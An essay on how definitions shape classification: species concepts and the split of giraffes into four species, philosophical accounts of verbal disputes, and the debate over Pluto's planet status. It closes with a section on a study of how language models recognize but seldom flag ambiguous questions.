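Kevin de Queiroz, a zoologist at the Smithsonian Institution, argues in *Species Concepts and Species Delimitation* (2007) that biologists have confused what a species is with how to find its boundaries. He thinks the rival concepts all define a species as a separately evolving metapopulation lineage, but differ because each adds another requirement, such as being unable to interbreed with others or having a distinctive feature.

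These additional properties usually appear at different times. After a river divides a population of mice, the two halves may first differ in how common certain genes are. Later, every mouse on one bank may have a marking that none on the other bank has. Much later, the two groups may become unable to produce fertile young together. The order can vary, and some of the changes may never happen. Biologists who require only a distinctive marking will recognize two species long before those who require infertility. They will agree about populations that separated very recently or long ago, but disagree about the ones in between.

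De Queiroz keeps the shared idea as the definition and treats everything else as evidence that lineages have separated. In *Ernst Mayr and the Modern Concept of Species* (2005), he rejects the implication of Mayr's definition that a species must be reproductively isolated. Infertile hybrids would still be strong evidence of separation, but two populations that produce fertile hybrids could also be separate species. The disagreement about Masai and reticulated giraffes would then be largely empirical.

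De Queiroz's proposal explains well why the different species concepts often agree, but it leaves open how separate two lineages must be, and for how long. Fish in two neighbouring ponds, for example, evolve separately until the next flood connects them. A biologist who counts every temporary separation will have a huge number of species that keeps changing, and one who wants fewer must choose a threshold. The proposal therefore reduces the conventional part of the question but doesn't remove it.

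### How the definition changes the count

Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under both a phylogenetic species concept and another one. The surveys that used a phylogenetic concept recognized 48% more species. These species also had smaller populations and ranges, as one would expect. Dividing the same organisms among 48% more species leaves the average species with about 68% (1/1.48) as many members.

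These cases were not a random sample of living things. Biologists may be more likely to reclassify a group when they suspect it contains several species, and a later survey may use better data. The 48% is therefore not a reliable estimate of what would happen if all biologists changed their definition.

Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016) avoided the first problem in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* by choosing birds at random. They drew 200 from a list of 9,159 species that earlier biologists had identified mostly from appearance under the biological concept. Three of the researchers each took a third of the sample and examined museum specimens from across each bird's range. They looked for populations with a clear difference in plumage pattern, colour or shape, and ignored differences only in size or shade. If one form changed gradually into another over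 a wide area, they counted one phylogenetic species. If the change happened within a narrow zone, or the populations lived apart, they counted two.

Of the 200 traditional species, 59% contained only one phylogenetic species, but one contained 11. The average was 1.97, which gives a world total of

9,159 × 1.97 ≈ 18,043 species

The 95% confidence interval, 15,845 to 20,470, reflects the chance involved in sampling 200 birds, but the estimate also depends on who examined them. The three researchers' averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48, which would give totals of roughly 15,200, 16,200 and 22,700. Barrowclough and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three sets, but each researcher had fewer than 70 species, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in judgement.

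They also checked the result with DNA. In published studies of 437 traditional species, they counted the populations that formed their own branches on a tree of mitochondrial DNA, and found an average of 2.4 per species. Applied to the whole list, this average gives about 22,000 species. They acknowledge that the figure may be too high, because geneticists tend to study birds they expect to vary. The average also rose from 1.4 at 50 degrees north to 3.5 near the equator, so the total depends on how many tropical birds the studies included.

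Barrowclough and colleagues conclude that the usual classification underestimates the diversity of birds by at least a factor of two. Their evidence supports the slightly different claim that traditional bird species contain about two distinct populations on average. A supporter of the biological concept could accept this and call the populations subspecies. The totals of 18,043 and 9,159 are counts of different things, so the higher total cannot by itself show that the lower one was wrong.

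Counting phylogenetic species required new observations, so their critics also oversimplify when they call increases of this kind "taxonomic inflation", meaning that biologists promote subspecies to species without discovering anything new. Biologists have named over 17,000 subspecies of birds, not counting the populations that carry their species' original names, but only about half matched a phylogenetic species. Many of the others are arbitrary sections of a gradual change in appearance. The phylogenetic count therefore gives biologists a reason to drop some old names as well as to promote others.

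In 2025 ornithologists published AviList, a checklist of about 11,000 species intended to replace several competing lists of the world's birds. Two researchers who use it can be sure they mean the same thing by a species name, which is useful whichever species concept is best. But their agreement is not evidence that the world contains 11,000 species of bird rather than 18,000.

### How one giraffe species became four

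Since Carl Linnaeus gave the giraffe its scientific name in 1758, biologists have proposed one to eleven species. Until recently, most accepted one species with nine subspecies. *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances* traces this classification mainly to analyses done about 60 years ago of coat patterns and geographic ranges. *Whole-genome analysis of giraffe supports four distinct species* suggests that it lasted because few people had studied giraffes in depth, and because giraffes had hybridized in captivity and, according to anecdotal reports, in the wild.

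In 2016, Fennessy's team compared DNA from all nine subspecies and proposed four species: northern, reticulated, Masai and southern. The team also found reasons to merge some subspecies. For example, the mitochondrial DNA did not distinguish the Masai giraffe from Thornicroft's giraffe, an isolated population in Zambia's Luangwa Valley.

A critical response, *How many species of giraffe are there?*, argued that biologists reach different totals because they use different datasets, statistical techniques and criteria. Fennessy's team replied that they had analysed genomic data, not merely offered another viewpoint. Both sides had a point, because biologists can collect more data and check whether a statistical technique is reliable, but they have to choose the criteria.

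The later whole-genome study again supported four species. According to Save Giraffes Now, a conservation charity, the four lineages separated between 230,000 and 370,000 years ago. The University of Cape Town's *UCT-led study confirms four giraffe species* (2025) reports that comparisons of giraffe skulls confirmed the division into four.

The skulls are a good test of the realist view. If the four genetic groups were only a convenient way to sort DNA, we would have little reason to expect their skulls to differ. The difference in skulls is therefore some evidence that the groups reflect real structure. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly four species, because subspecies can also differ in shape, and several researchers worked on both the genes and the skulls.

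The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, set up a task force in late 2024 to decide the matter. The IUCN Species Survival Commission's *Quarterly Report* (2025) describes how the task force worked. It considered genetics, the shape of skulls and bones, and natural barriers such as rivers and rift valleys. It scored each proposed group green for strong evidence, yellow for mixed evidence or red for weak evidence. Four groups consistently scored green in several categories. Others had some distinctive features, but not enough for the task force to recognize them as species.

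The IUCN announced the result on 21 August 2025. Its report, *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe*, recognizes four species and seven subspecies. Reticulated giraffes have no subspecies, northern giraffes have three, and Masai and southern giraffes have two each.

In the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision*, Axel Janke, who led the genetic research with Fennessy, compares the differences between giraffe species to those between brown bears and polar bears. To be consistent, biologists who treat the bears as two species should have a reason for treating equally different giraffes as one. But brown and polar bears sometimes interbreed in the wild and have fertile young, so a strict supporter of the biological species concept could answer this argument by classifying the bears as one species.

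The decision combined measurements with choices:

| Measured or estimated | Chosen |
|---|---|
| How much the groups' DNA differs, and when they separated | How much difference, or how long a separation, makes a species |
| How the shapes of their skulls differ | How much weight to give skulls compared with genes |
| Where they live and how often they interbreed | Whether occasional hybrids matter |
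| How strong the evidence for each group is | Where to put the boundaries between green, yellow and red |

Some classifications would have been wrong under any of the three concepts. The old list separated Rothschild's giraffe from the Nubian giraffe, but geneticists found no difference between them, and the IUCN merged the two. Finding this mistake did not require a new definition of a subspecies. But a biologist who accepts all the measurements and still prefers one species with several subspecies has not made a factual error, and would make one only by denying that the four groups are distinct.

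### What follows for conservation

The Convention on Migratory Species' *Proposal for a Concerted Action for the Masai Giraffe* (2025), which Ethiopia submitted, gives population estimates for the old subspecies. Adding them up within the new species gives:

| New species | Estimated number | Share of all giraffes | Trend over about 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 5,400 | 5% | Some populations fell by over 80%, others grew |
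| Reticulated | 15,900 | 14% | Fell by about 56% |
| Masai | 35,600 | 32% | Fell by about half |
| Southern | 54,800 | 49% | The Angolan subspecies grew markedly |

The surveys come from different years, mostly in the 2010s, so the figures are approximate. They add up to nearly 112,000 giraffes, whether there is one species or four. As a single species, giraffes had declined by 36 to 40% over three generations. The Red List's thresholds for this kind of decline are 30% for Vulnerable, 50% for Endangered and 80% for Critically Endangered, so the IUCN listed the giraffe as Vulnerable. Growth in the south had partly hidden much steeper declines elsewhere.

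The thresholds are conventions too, and they can make a small uncertainty important. The estimated decline of Masai giraffes in Kenya and Tanzania was 49 to 51%, which spans the boundary between Vulnerable and Endangered, and the IUCN chose Endangered.

However, conservationists could detect these declines without dividing giraffes into four species. By 2019 the IUCN had assessed most of the subspecies separately and had listed the Kordofan and Nubian giraffes, both subspecies of the northern giraffe, as Critically Endangered. The new classification matters more for laws and funding. The IUCN Species Survival Commission points out that international agreements and legal protections often apply to whole species, so the northern giraffe can now receive protection that the giraffe as a whole might not need.

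Merging groups can have the opposite effect. By the old estimates, there were about 650 Nubian giraffes, after a 95% decline, and about 2,100 Rothschild's giraffes, whose numbers were increasing. The merged subspecies has about 2,750 giraffes, so it sounds safer than the Nubian giraffe did on its own, although the merger did not make any giraffe safer.

The IUCN planned to reassess each giraffe species for the Red List in 2025 and 2026. Preliminary findings in 2025 suggested that three of the four might qualify as threatened. In July 2026, *Três das quatro espécies de girafas estão a recuperar, mas ameaças persistem* (Rações, 2026) reported that three of the four were recovering. Both can be true, because a population can have grown recently and still be much smaller than it was 30 years ago.

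Conservationists have a motive for splitting species, since a new species is likely to attract money and protection. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* questions whether conservation aims are influencing taxonomy, since splitting a species leaves smaller populations that more easily meet the criteria for being threatened. The giraffe case gives some support to this concern, because the foundation that campaigned for giraffes also helped lead the research. Such a motive could affect how much difference in DNA or skulls a biologist thinks is enough to separate two species, though it cannot change the DNA or skulls themselves.

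Governments can also protect a population without calling it a species. American law covers subspecies and distinct populations of vertebrates. Kenya has fully protected Nubian and Rothschild's giraffes since 2013, when the IUCN still recognized only one giraffe species.

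## Disputes about words, and the case of Pluto

Two biologists can agree about every giraffe skull and every hybrid even if one counts one species of giraffe and the other counts four. Philosophers call a disagreement a verbal dispute when it exists only because the two sides use a word differently. Knoll discusses a standard example, the word "billion", which means a thousand million in America and used to mean a million million in Britain. An American could therefore have said that the Earth is more than a billion years old, and a Briton could have denied it, even though both believed it was about 4,500 million years old.

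Most verbal disputes are harder to recognize than one about "billion", because few words are as easy to define. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to identify such disputes without first defining the disputed word.

### The man and the squirrel

His best-known example comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree, but the squirrel also moves round it, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because its belly faces him the whole time. James thought that once people made this distinction, they would have nothing left to argue about.

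James needed two clear definitions, and people often cannot supply them. The narrator of *Moby-Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood and other fish do not. He could agree with a zoologist about everything in a whale's body, though neither has a neat definition of "fish". Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Bar the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
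2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, about which the parties still disagree. It must be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original dispute too.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it is not itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about something other than words. If there is none, the dispute was verbal.

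If we bar the phrase "go round", James's two parties agree about where the man stood at each moment and which way the squirrel faced, so their dispute was verbal. Two neighbours might disagree about whether a man is a murderer. If we bar the word "murderer", they may still disagree about whether he stabbed his wife, and fingerprints could help to settle that.

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. If one person thinks that the squirrel stayed still and another thinks that it moved, their disagreement about the sentence "The man went round the squirrel" may be factual. Every sentence might be the subject of a verbal dispute between some people and a factual one between others. Chalmers uses this point to avoid part of Quine's attack on definitions. He classifies disputes between particular people, so he needs no general division between definitions and factual statements.

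Chalmers does not avoid the problem completely, since the third step requires judging whether the remaining disagreement is verbal. He accepts this and describes the method as a way of using clear cases to judge unclear ones.

### Numbered senses and bedrock concepts

When a dispute is over a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends giving each side's definition its own numbered word. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We can call the first freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and ban plain "freedom". The philosophers may then discover that they disagree about whether people need freedom₂ to deserve blame. If so, their dispute was not only about a word, and they can now state it more clearly. Or they may agree about what each is good for and differ only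 about which one deserves the name "freedom". The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly publishes six unemployment rates, U-1 to U-6, which lets economists discuss six kinds of unemployment without arguing about which is the real one.

If someone still asks which of the two really is freedom, Chalmers replies that the question can only be about how people use the word or how they should use it. He calls it "fetishistic" to value the answer for any other reason. A believer in natural kinds might disagree, because one definition may match a real grouping and the other may not. But the believer can state what follows from this without using the word "freedom", for example that things that fit the first definition will share many further properties. If the other side denies this, the method has revealed a factual dispute.

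The method fails when people have no other words for their disagreement. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is right to break a promise to help a stranger. One thinks that only the consequences matter, and the other thinks that a promise binds even when breaking it would do more good. If we bar "right", they can restate the dispute with "ought" or "duty". Once we bar every moral word, they agree about the promise, the stranger and the consequences, and cannot say what they disagree about. The third step would classify their dispute as verbal, but few people would accept that.

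Chalmers concludes that "ought" may express a bedrock concept, one so basic that nobody can explain a dispute about it in more basic terms. His other candidates include consciousness and existence. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, and still disagree about whether it has experiences.

Chalmers thinks bedrock concepts are rare. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine and uses but not about whether it is a car, it would be absurd to say that "car" is bedrock. But people also disagree about which concepts are bedrock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that once we know what an animal can detect, remember and report, no further question about its consciousness remains, but Chalmers disagrees. Applying the method to consciousness would not settle this, because they would interpret the result differently. Holists may also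 deny that some concepts are more basic than others, and Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against them.

### Three rival accounts

An acquaintance of the philosopher Eli Hirsch insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. In *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, Hirsch (2005) imagines a community that speaks ordinary English, except that everyone talks about cups as his acquaintance does. A visiting linguist could conclude that these people make a mistake whenever they look at a glass, or that their word "cup" also covers glasses. The second interpretation is more charitable and much more plausible, so "A glass is a cup" is true in their language. Hirsch's claim that a glass is not a cup is true in the language of people who talk as he does. Hirsch calls a dispute verbal when each side would be speaking the truth in a community that talked the way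 that side does. The only real question is which side speaks ordinary English, and in this case Hirsch does.

Charitable interpretation must have limits, because otherwise every dispute would be verbal. Another of Hirsch's friends claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the thrower's hand. A linguist could try to find a meaning of "faster" that makes this true. But the friend would withdraw the claim after seeing a few experiments, and so would a community of people like him, which suggests that they mean what we mean and are wrong about balls. Whether people would withdraw a claim after seeing evidence is a useful sign in other cases too, since measurements can persuade people to withdraw a hypothesis, while no measurement of a glass would have changed the acquaintance's mind about cups.

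Hirsch and Chalmers disagree about cases in which someone has misunderstood a word but would notice on reflection. Suppose Sue said something false that she believed. Ann says that Sue did not lie. Bob says that she did, because he assumes that any false statement is a lie, though he would change his mind if he thought about what "lie" means. A whole community of people like Bob would also change their minds, so a charitable linguist would conclude that they mean the same by "lie" as we do and have made a mistake. Hirsch's test therefore seems to make the dispute non-verbal. Chalmers counts it as verbal because Ann and Bob agree about what Sue said and believed. Chalmers's answer is more useful for deciding whether to look for more evidence, since learning more about Sue would not settle the dispute. Hirsch's test is better for identifying who said something false.

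On Carrie Jenkins's 2014 account, two people have a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely seem to disagree but "do not disagree over the subject matter(s)", and seem to disagree only because they use some part of language differently. The account fits the "billion" example well, since the American and the Briton agree about the age of the Earth.

Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, tests Jenkins's account on a conversation in a Dublin pub. A man says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and a woman replies that he won with 69.8%. The man means the primary in Alaska and the woman means the one in Hawaii, and both figures are correct. They have clearly misunderstood each other. Jenkins allows the context to determine whether they are discussing one subject, Sanders's results, or two. Miller objects that we cannot judge whether a dispute is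 merely verbal until we know how to identify its subject, and that Jenkins does not explain how.

Miller uses common ground in place of subject matter. Common ground is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's term for what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and believes the others accept. A dispute is merely verbal if both claims are already in the common ground and the speakers don't notice because they use words differently. In the pub example, both people accept both results.

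This change also helps with people who argue for views they do not hold. In Miller's example, a teacher defends the existence of universals (properties that many things can share, such as redness) to make a student think harder. Jenkins requires sincere speakers, so she can say only that such a dispute would be merely verbal if the teacher were sincere. Miller requires only that the teacher accept the claim during the lesson.

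But suppose the man in the pub had never heard the result from Hawaii and the woman had never heard the one from Alaska. They would misunderstand each other in the same way, but neither result would be common ground. Miller's definition, read strictly, would no longer count their dispute as merely verbal, while Jenkins's still would. Jenkins's notion of subject matter is vague, but it seems closer to what makes such arguments pointless.

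| Account | When a dispute is verbal | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | It arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means | Moral disputes, in which people run out of other words |
| Hirsch | Each side would speak truly in a community that talked as it does | Bob, who would soon correct his use of "lie" |
| Jenkins | The parties agree about the subject and only seem not to | Deciding whether two elections are one subject |
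| Miller | Both claims are common ground and nobody notices | Speakers who each know only one of the two results |

### Why astronomers defined "planet"

The American astronomer Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and for most of the century schools taught that the Sun had nine planets. In the 1990s astronomers began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, in a region called the Kuiper Belt. Then, in 2005, a team found Eris, which is even farther away. According to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), Eris is slightly smaller across than Pluto but about 25% more massive. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris, and nobody knew how many similar bodies remained to be found.

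The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming objects in space, took up the question at its General Assembly in Prague in August 2006. Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, writes that some of the proposals would have raised the number of planets to as many as 14. The definition that passed has three conditions. A planet is a body that:

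- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two but not the third. The IAU called bodies like it "dwarf planets" and decided that these were not planets. On the same day it rejected an amendment that would have named the other eight "classical planets" and left dwarf planets as a second kind of planet. Only 91 people voted for it. If the amendment had passed, textbooks could have gone on calling Pluto a planet, and no astronomer would have needed to change any belief about Pluto.

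Only 424 astronomers voted, fewer than 5% of the IAU's nearly 9,000 members, and critics have complained about this ever since. Their complaint makes sense for a convention, because a definition that most of a community ignores has not really been adopted. It wouldn't apply to a fact such as the mass of Eris, which doesn't depend on how many astronomers vote.

### How far Pluto is from clearing its orbit

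Some astronomers complain that the third condition is vague. One of them told National Geographic that "Not even Earth or Jupiter have cleared their orbits", since asteroids share space with both. In 2015 Jean-Luc Margot, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a way to make the condition precise. He estimated how massive a body must be to clear its orbit during its star's lifetime, and divided the body's actual mass by this figure. For a body that orbits the Sun, the result is

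Π = 807 × m ÷ a^(9/8)

where m is its mass compared with the Earth's and a is its average distance from the Sun compared with the Earth's. A body with a Π of 1 or more can clear its orbit. The Earth has m = 1 and a = 1, so its Π is 807. For Pluto, m is 0.00218 and a is 39.5, which gives

Π = 807 × 0.00218 ÷ 62.5 ≈ 0.028

The Earth therefore has about 800 times the mass it needs, and Pluto has about 3% of the mass it needs.

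| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 318 | 5.2 | 40,000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 807 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.52 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.77 | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.028 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 68 | 0.02 |

Mars has the lowest value of the eight planets, but its value is more than a thousand times that of Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. The vagueness of "cleared" therefore makes no difference to Pluto's status. Astronomers know Pluto's mass to within 1% from the orbit of its moon Charon, and Pluto would need about 36 times that mass to reach 1 at its present distance, so there is no empirical doubt about its status under the IAU's definition.

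Under the formula, a body's classification depends on its distance from the Sun as well as its mass, which many planetary scientists dislike. Pluto would qualify as a planet in the Earth's orbit, where its Π would be about 1.8, and Mercury would not qualify in Pluto's orbit, where its Π would be about 0.7. A geologist who studied either body would find it strange to reclassify it after such a move, but an astronomer who studies how planetary systems develop might not, because the move would change how much the body affects its neighbours.

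### Two other definitions

In 2017 a group of planetary scientists that included Kirby Runyon and Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, proposed a geophysical definition of a planet: put simply, a round body in space that is smaller than a star, whatever it orbits. This definition adds Pluto, Eris and Ceres, as well as the Moon and the other large moons, which brings the number of known planets in the solar system to about 110. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, reports that many astronomers are reluctant to readmit Pluto partly because the list of planets would be so long.

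Another defect of the IAU's definition is that it requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so none of the roughly 6,000 known worlds around other stars can satisfy it. In 2018 the IAU adopted a separate working definition for these worlds, which also includes a condition about clearing the orbit. In 2024 Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang proposed replacing both definitions with one based on numerical thresholds. Under their definition, a planet orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs (bodies between planets and stars in mass) or remnants of dead stars, and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Pluto has about an eighth of the minimum mass, while Mercury, the lightest of the eight planets, has more than three times the minimum.

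The authors chose the round figure of 10²³ kilograms, but it falls in a wide gap that exists regardless of their choice. Eris has a mass of 1.7 × 10²² kilograms and Mercury 3.3 × 10²³, and no known body that orbits the Sun directly has a mass between them. Any threshold in this gap would select the same eight planets.

The IAU did not vote on the proposal at its General Assembly in August 2024 and has not changed the definition since. Its next assembly is due in Rome in August 2027. There is now political pressure as well. Pearson reports that Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that he was in the camp of "Make Pluto a Planet Again". NASA cannot change the IAU's definition, though it could use a different one in its own publications.

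### What is left when nobody may say "planet"

We can now apply the method of elimination. With "planet" barred, both sides agree that Pluto orbits the Sun, is round, has glaciers and a thin atmosphere, and has far too little mass to clear its orbit. If we number the definitions, they can also agree about every entry in this table:

| Body | Planet₁ (IAU, 2006) | Planet₂ (geophysical, 2017) | Planet₃ (mass thresholds, 2024) |
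|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pluto | No | Yes | No |
| The Moon | No | Yes | No, because it orbits the Earth |
| A Jupiter-sized world around another star | No | Yes | Yes |
| A world that has escaped from its star | No | Yes | No |
| Total in the solar system | 8 | About 110 | 8 |

A few factual differences remain. National Geographic gives Eris about 25% more mass than Pluto, while Pearson puts the difference at around a third. Astronomers can check this by timing the orbit of Eris's moon, however they define "planet". But nobody's view about Pluto depends on which figure is right, so this difference is not part of the dispute.

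The parties may also disagree about whether scientific terms should be chosen for their usefulness or out of respect for tradition. Chalmers considers disagreements like this, which are not about words in the way the dispute over "planet" is. He sets them aside because they affect the answer about Pluto only through what "planet" should mean, and he calls the dispute over Pluto "manifestly verbal".

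Astronomers faced a similar question in July 2026, when they reported a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf every 171 days, while the brown dwarf orbits a star. According to National Geographic, they were not sure whether to call this world a planet or a moon. Measuring its orbit more accurately would not help them decide.

### Negotiating what a word should mean

Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. This worked for the dispute about the squirrel but has not worked for the one about Pluto, partly because the astronomers already understand one another.

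Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* distinguishes merely verbal disputes, which rest on a misunderstanding, from wholly verbal ones, which need not. For example, customers in New York City pay a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and the state's official list of sandwiches includes burritos. Two legislators could agree about what is in a burrito, know that they use "sandwich" differently, and still have good reason to argue about whether a burrito is a sandwich, because the answer affects how much customers pay.

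The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell introduced the term "metalinguistic negotiation" in 2013 for a dispute in which people use a word to argue about how it ought to be used. A legislator who says "Burritos aren't sandwiches" may be recommending a definition of "sandwich" without saying so. On this view, astronomers who say "Pluto is a planet" and those who say "Pluto is not a planet" may both be saying something true in their own sense of the word. They still disagree about which sense the community should adopt.

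It is puzzling that a sentence about Pluto can express an opinion about a word, and Kocurek writes that Plunkett and Sundell say little about how this works. Kocurek proposes that a speaker has a plan for using each word and expresses that plan by using it. If one person says "I plan to use 'planet' so that it includes Pluto" and another says "I plan to use it so that it doesn't", both statements can be true, and they hardly sound like an argument. "Pluto is a planet" and "No, it isn't" do sound like one, because they express plans that nobody can adopt at the same time.

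Kocurek adds that how someone uses a word can differ from how they think people should use it. He imagines a man who admits that the IAU's definition is better but goes on calling Pluto a planet because he learned to at school. The astrophysicist Alice Zurlo is close to a real example. She accepts the IAU's decision and isn't arguing over how others should use the word, but she told National Geographic that "Pluto will always be a planet to me."

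No observation can settle a metalinguistic negotiation, but people can still conduct it well or badly. The good arguments about Pluto concern how each definition is useful to scientists. A body that has cleared its orbit has controlled what happened to the smaller bodies around it, so planet₁ is useful to people who study how planetary systems form. A round body is massive enough for its own gravity to shape it, and many round bodies have layered interiors and active surfaces, so planet₂ is useful to people who compare the geology of Pluto, Mars and Titan. Both arguments rest on facts that the other side can check.

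Philip Metzger, a planetary scientist who supports the geophysical definition, and his colleagues searched two centuries of research papers and found only one, from 1802, that used orbit-clearing to separate planets from other bodies. This undermines any claim that the IAU merely wrote down what astronomers already meant. It does not show that the new definition is bad, since scientists often have reason to improve on old usage.

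Other arguments are poor. Cooper mentions Americans who wanted Pluto to remain a planet because an American discovered it. The discoverer's nationality has no bearing on what the word is useful for, and Tombaugh discovered the same body whatever anyone calls it. The worry that children would have too many names to learn is a weak argument for a research definition, though it has some force in a classroom. Even there, if there were 110 planets, a teacher could explain the main types and skip most of the names, as chemistry teachers do with compounds.

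Research and teaching may not need the same answer. Geologists can use planet₂ in their papers as long as they say so, and dynamicists can use planet₁ in theirs with little trouble. School textbook writers usually want one list. They have some reason to follow the IAU, because pupils will meet its list elsewhere, but that reason would disappear if the IAU changed its definition. Paul Byrne, a planetary astronomer who thinks that Pluto and the other dwarf planets are all planets, told Cooper that the 2006 decision had done harm by changing how the public sees them. If he is right that people lose interest in a world when they hear that it is not a planet, that is a reason to teach a broader definition. Researchers could test whether people do lose interest by describing Pluto as a planet to one group of pupils but not to another.

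### Do speakers know that they are arguing about words?

The usual objection to Plunkett and Sundell is that most people in these disputes would reject their description. Somebody who insists that Pluto is a planet will probably say she is talking about Pluto, not about the word "planet". It seems presumptuous for a philosopher to tell her that she is wrong about her own topic.

Plunkett and Sundell replied in 2021 that people can communicate something without being able to explain how. A teacher who says "Some of the pupils passed" usually conveys that some failed, but she might struggle to say why, since her words would also be true if everyone had passed. People's descriptions of their own disputes are therefore only one kind of evidence. Another is what they do when they learn that the other side uses the word differently. People who were confused about "billion" stop arguing. If the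 two sides keep arguing, and all their reasons concern what the word should cover, it is reasonable to conclude that they disagree about that.

The reply is convincing for Pluto, where the objection was never very strong. The IAU voted on a resolution to define a word, and Byrne concedes that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto." The reply is less convincing when a speaker thinks there is something to discover. An astronomer who believes that planets are a natural kind could say he is arguing about what planets are, just as chemists once argued about what acids are. He should then be able to say, without using "planet", what else he expects these bodies to have in common. If he can, his dispute is partly empirical.

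Moral disputes are even harder to classify. Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals would not accept that they are negotiating how to use the word "wrong", and they may not be able to restate their disagreement without a moral word. If Chalmers is right about bedrock concepts, being unable to restate it is not evidence that their dispute is verbal.

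## What language models do when a question has several correct answers

Astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet can explain which definition they use, but someone who asks a chatbot has often not chosen one. The model must then choose a definition, mention several or ask which one the person means. Philosophers of language would call this an underspecified question. It has several correct answers because it leaves something open, such as a definition, a time, a measure or a fact about the person asking. A model can respond with a silent reading, an answer that is true under one unstated interpretation. Or it can add a flag, a few words that name the convention or assumption behind the answer.

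Most of the research concerns everyday questions about television programmes, football clubs and investments, and very little of it concerns conventions in science.

### Recognizing ambiguity and asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. Human annotators found several interpretations for 575 questions and only one for the other 425. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the dates differed between the United States and Britain.

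The models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. They included six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and two small Qwen models. The paper describes its two Claude models as version 3.5, although one results table lists version 4.5, which was released in autumn 2025.

In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they simply answered it, and a separate model checked whether each response asked for clarification. These are the results for six of the ten:

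| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Nine of the ten models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them when answering. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't indicate it in their answers.

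The middle column makes this conclusion less certain. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognize all the ambiguous ones without being able to tell them from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two, calling 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but also 68% of the clear ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with a difference of about 24 percentage points, so they seem to have had some information about ambiguity that they didn't use. The few requests for clarification were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku made them slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

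Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, similar to what a chatbot with a search tool would find. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but most models identified the ambiguity less often. GPT-4o's recognition rate fell from 80% to 62%, and its responses no longer included requests for clarification. Eight of the ten models got better at identifying clear questions. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer, which would explain both changes. A web page that lists seven continents could have the same effect on a question about continents.

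The study can't show how often models state their assumptions, because the checking model was checking only for explicit questions and refusals, so "Pluto is not a planet under the 2006 definition" would have counted as a plain answer. Its labels are also inconsistent: for GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, it found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a request for clarification in 0.3% and no refusals, yet it labeled only 91.7% as containing just an answer. The rates may therefore be off by several points, but that is too little to explain the gap between how often models recognize ambiguity and how often they ask about it.

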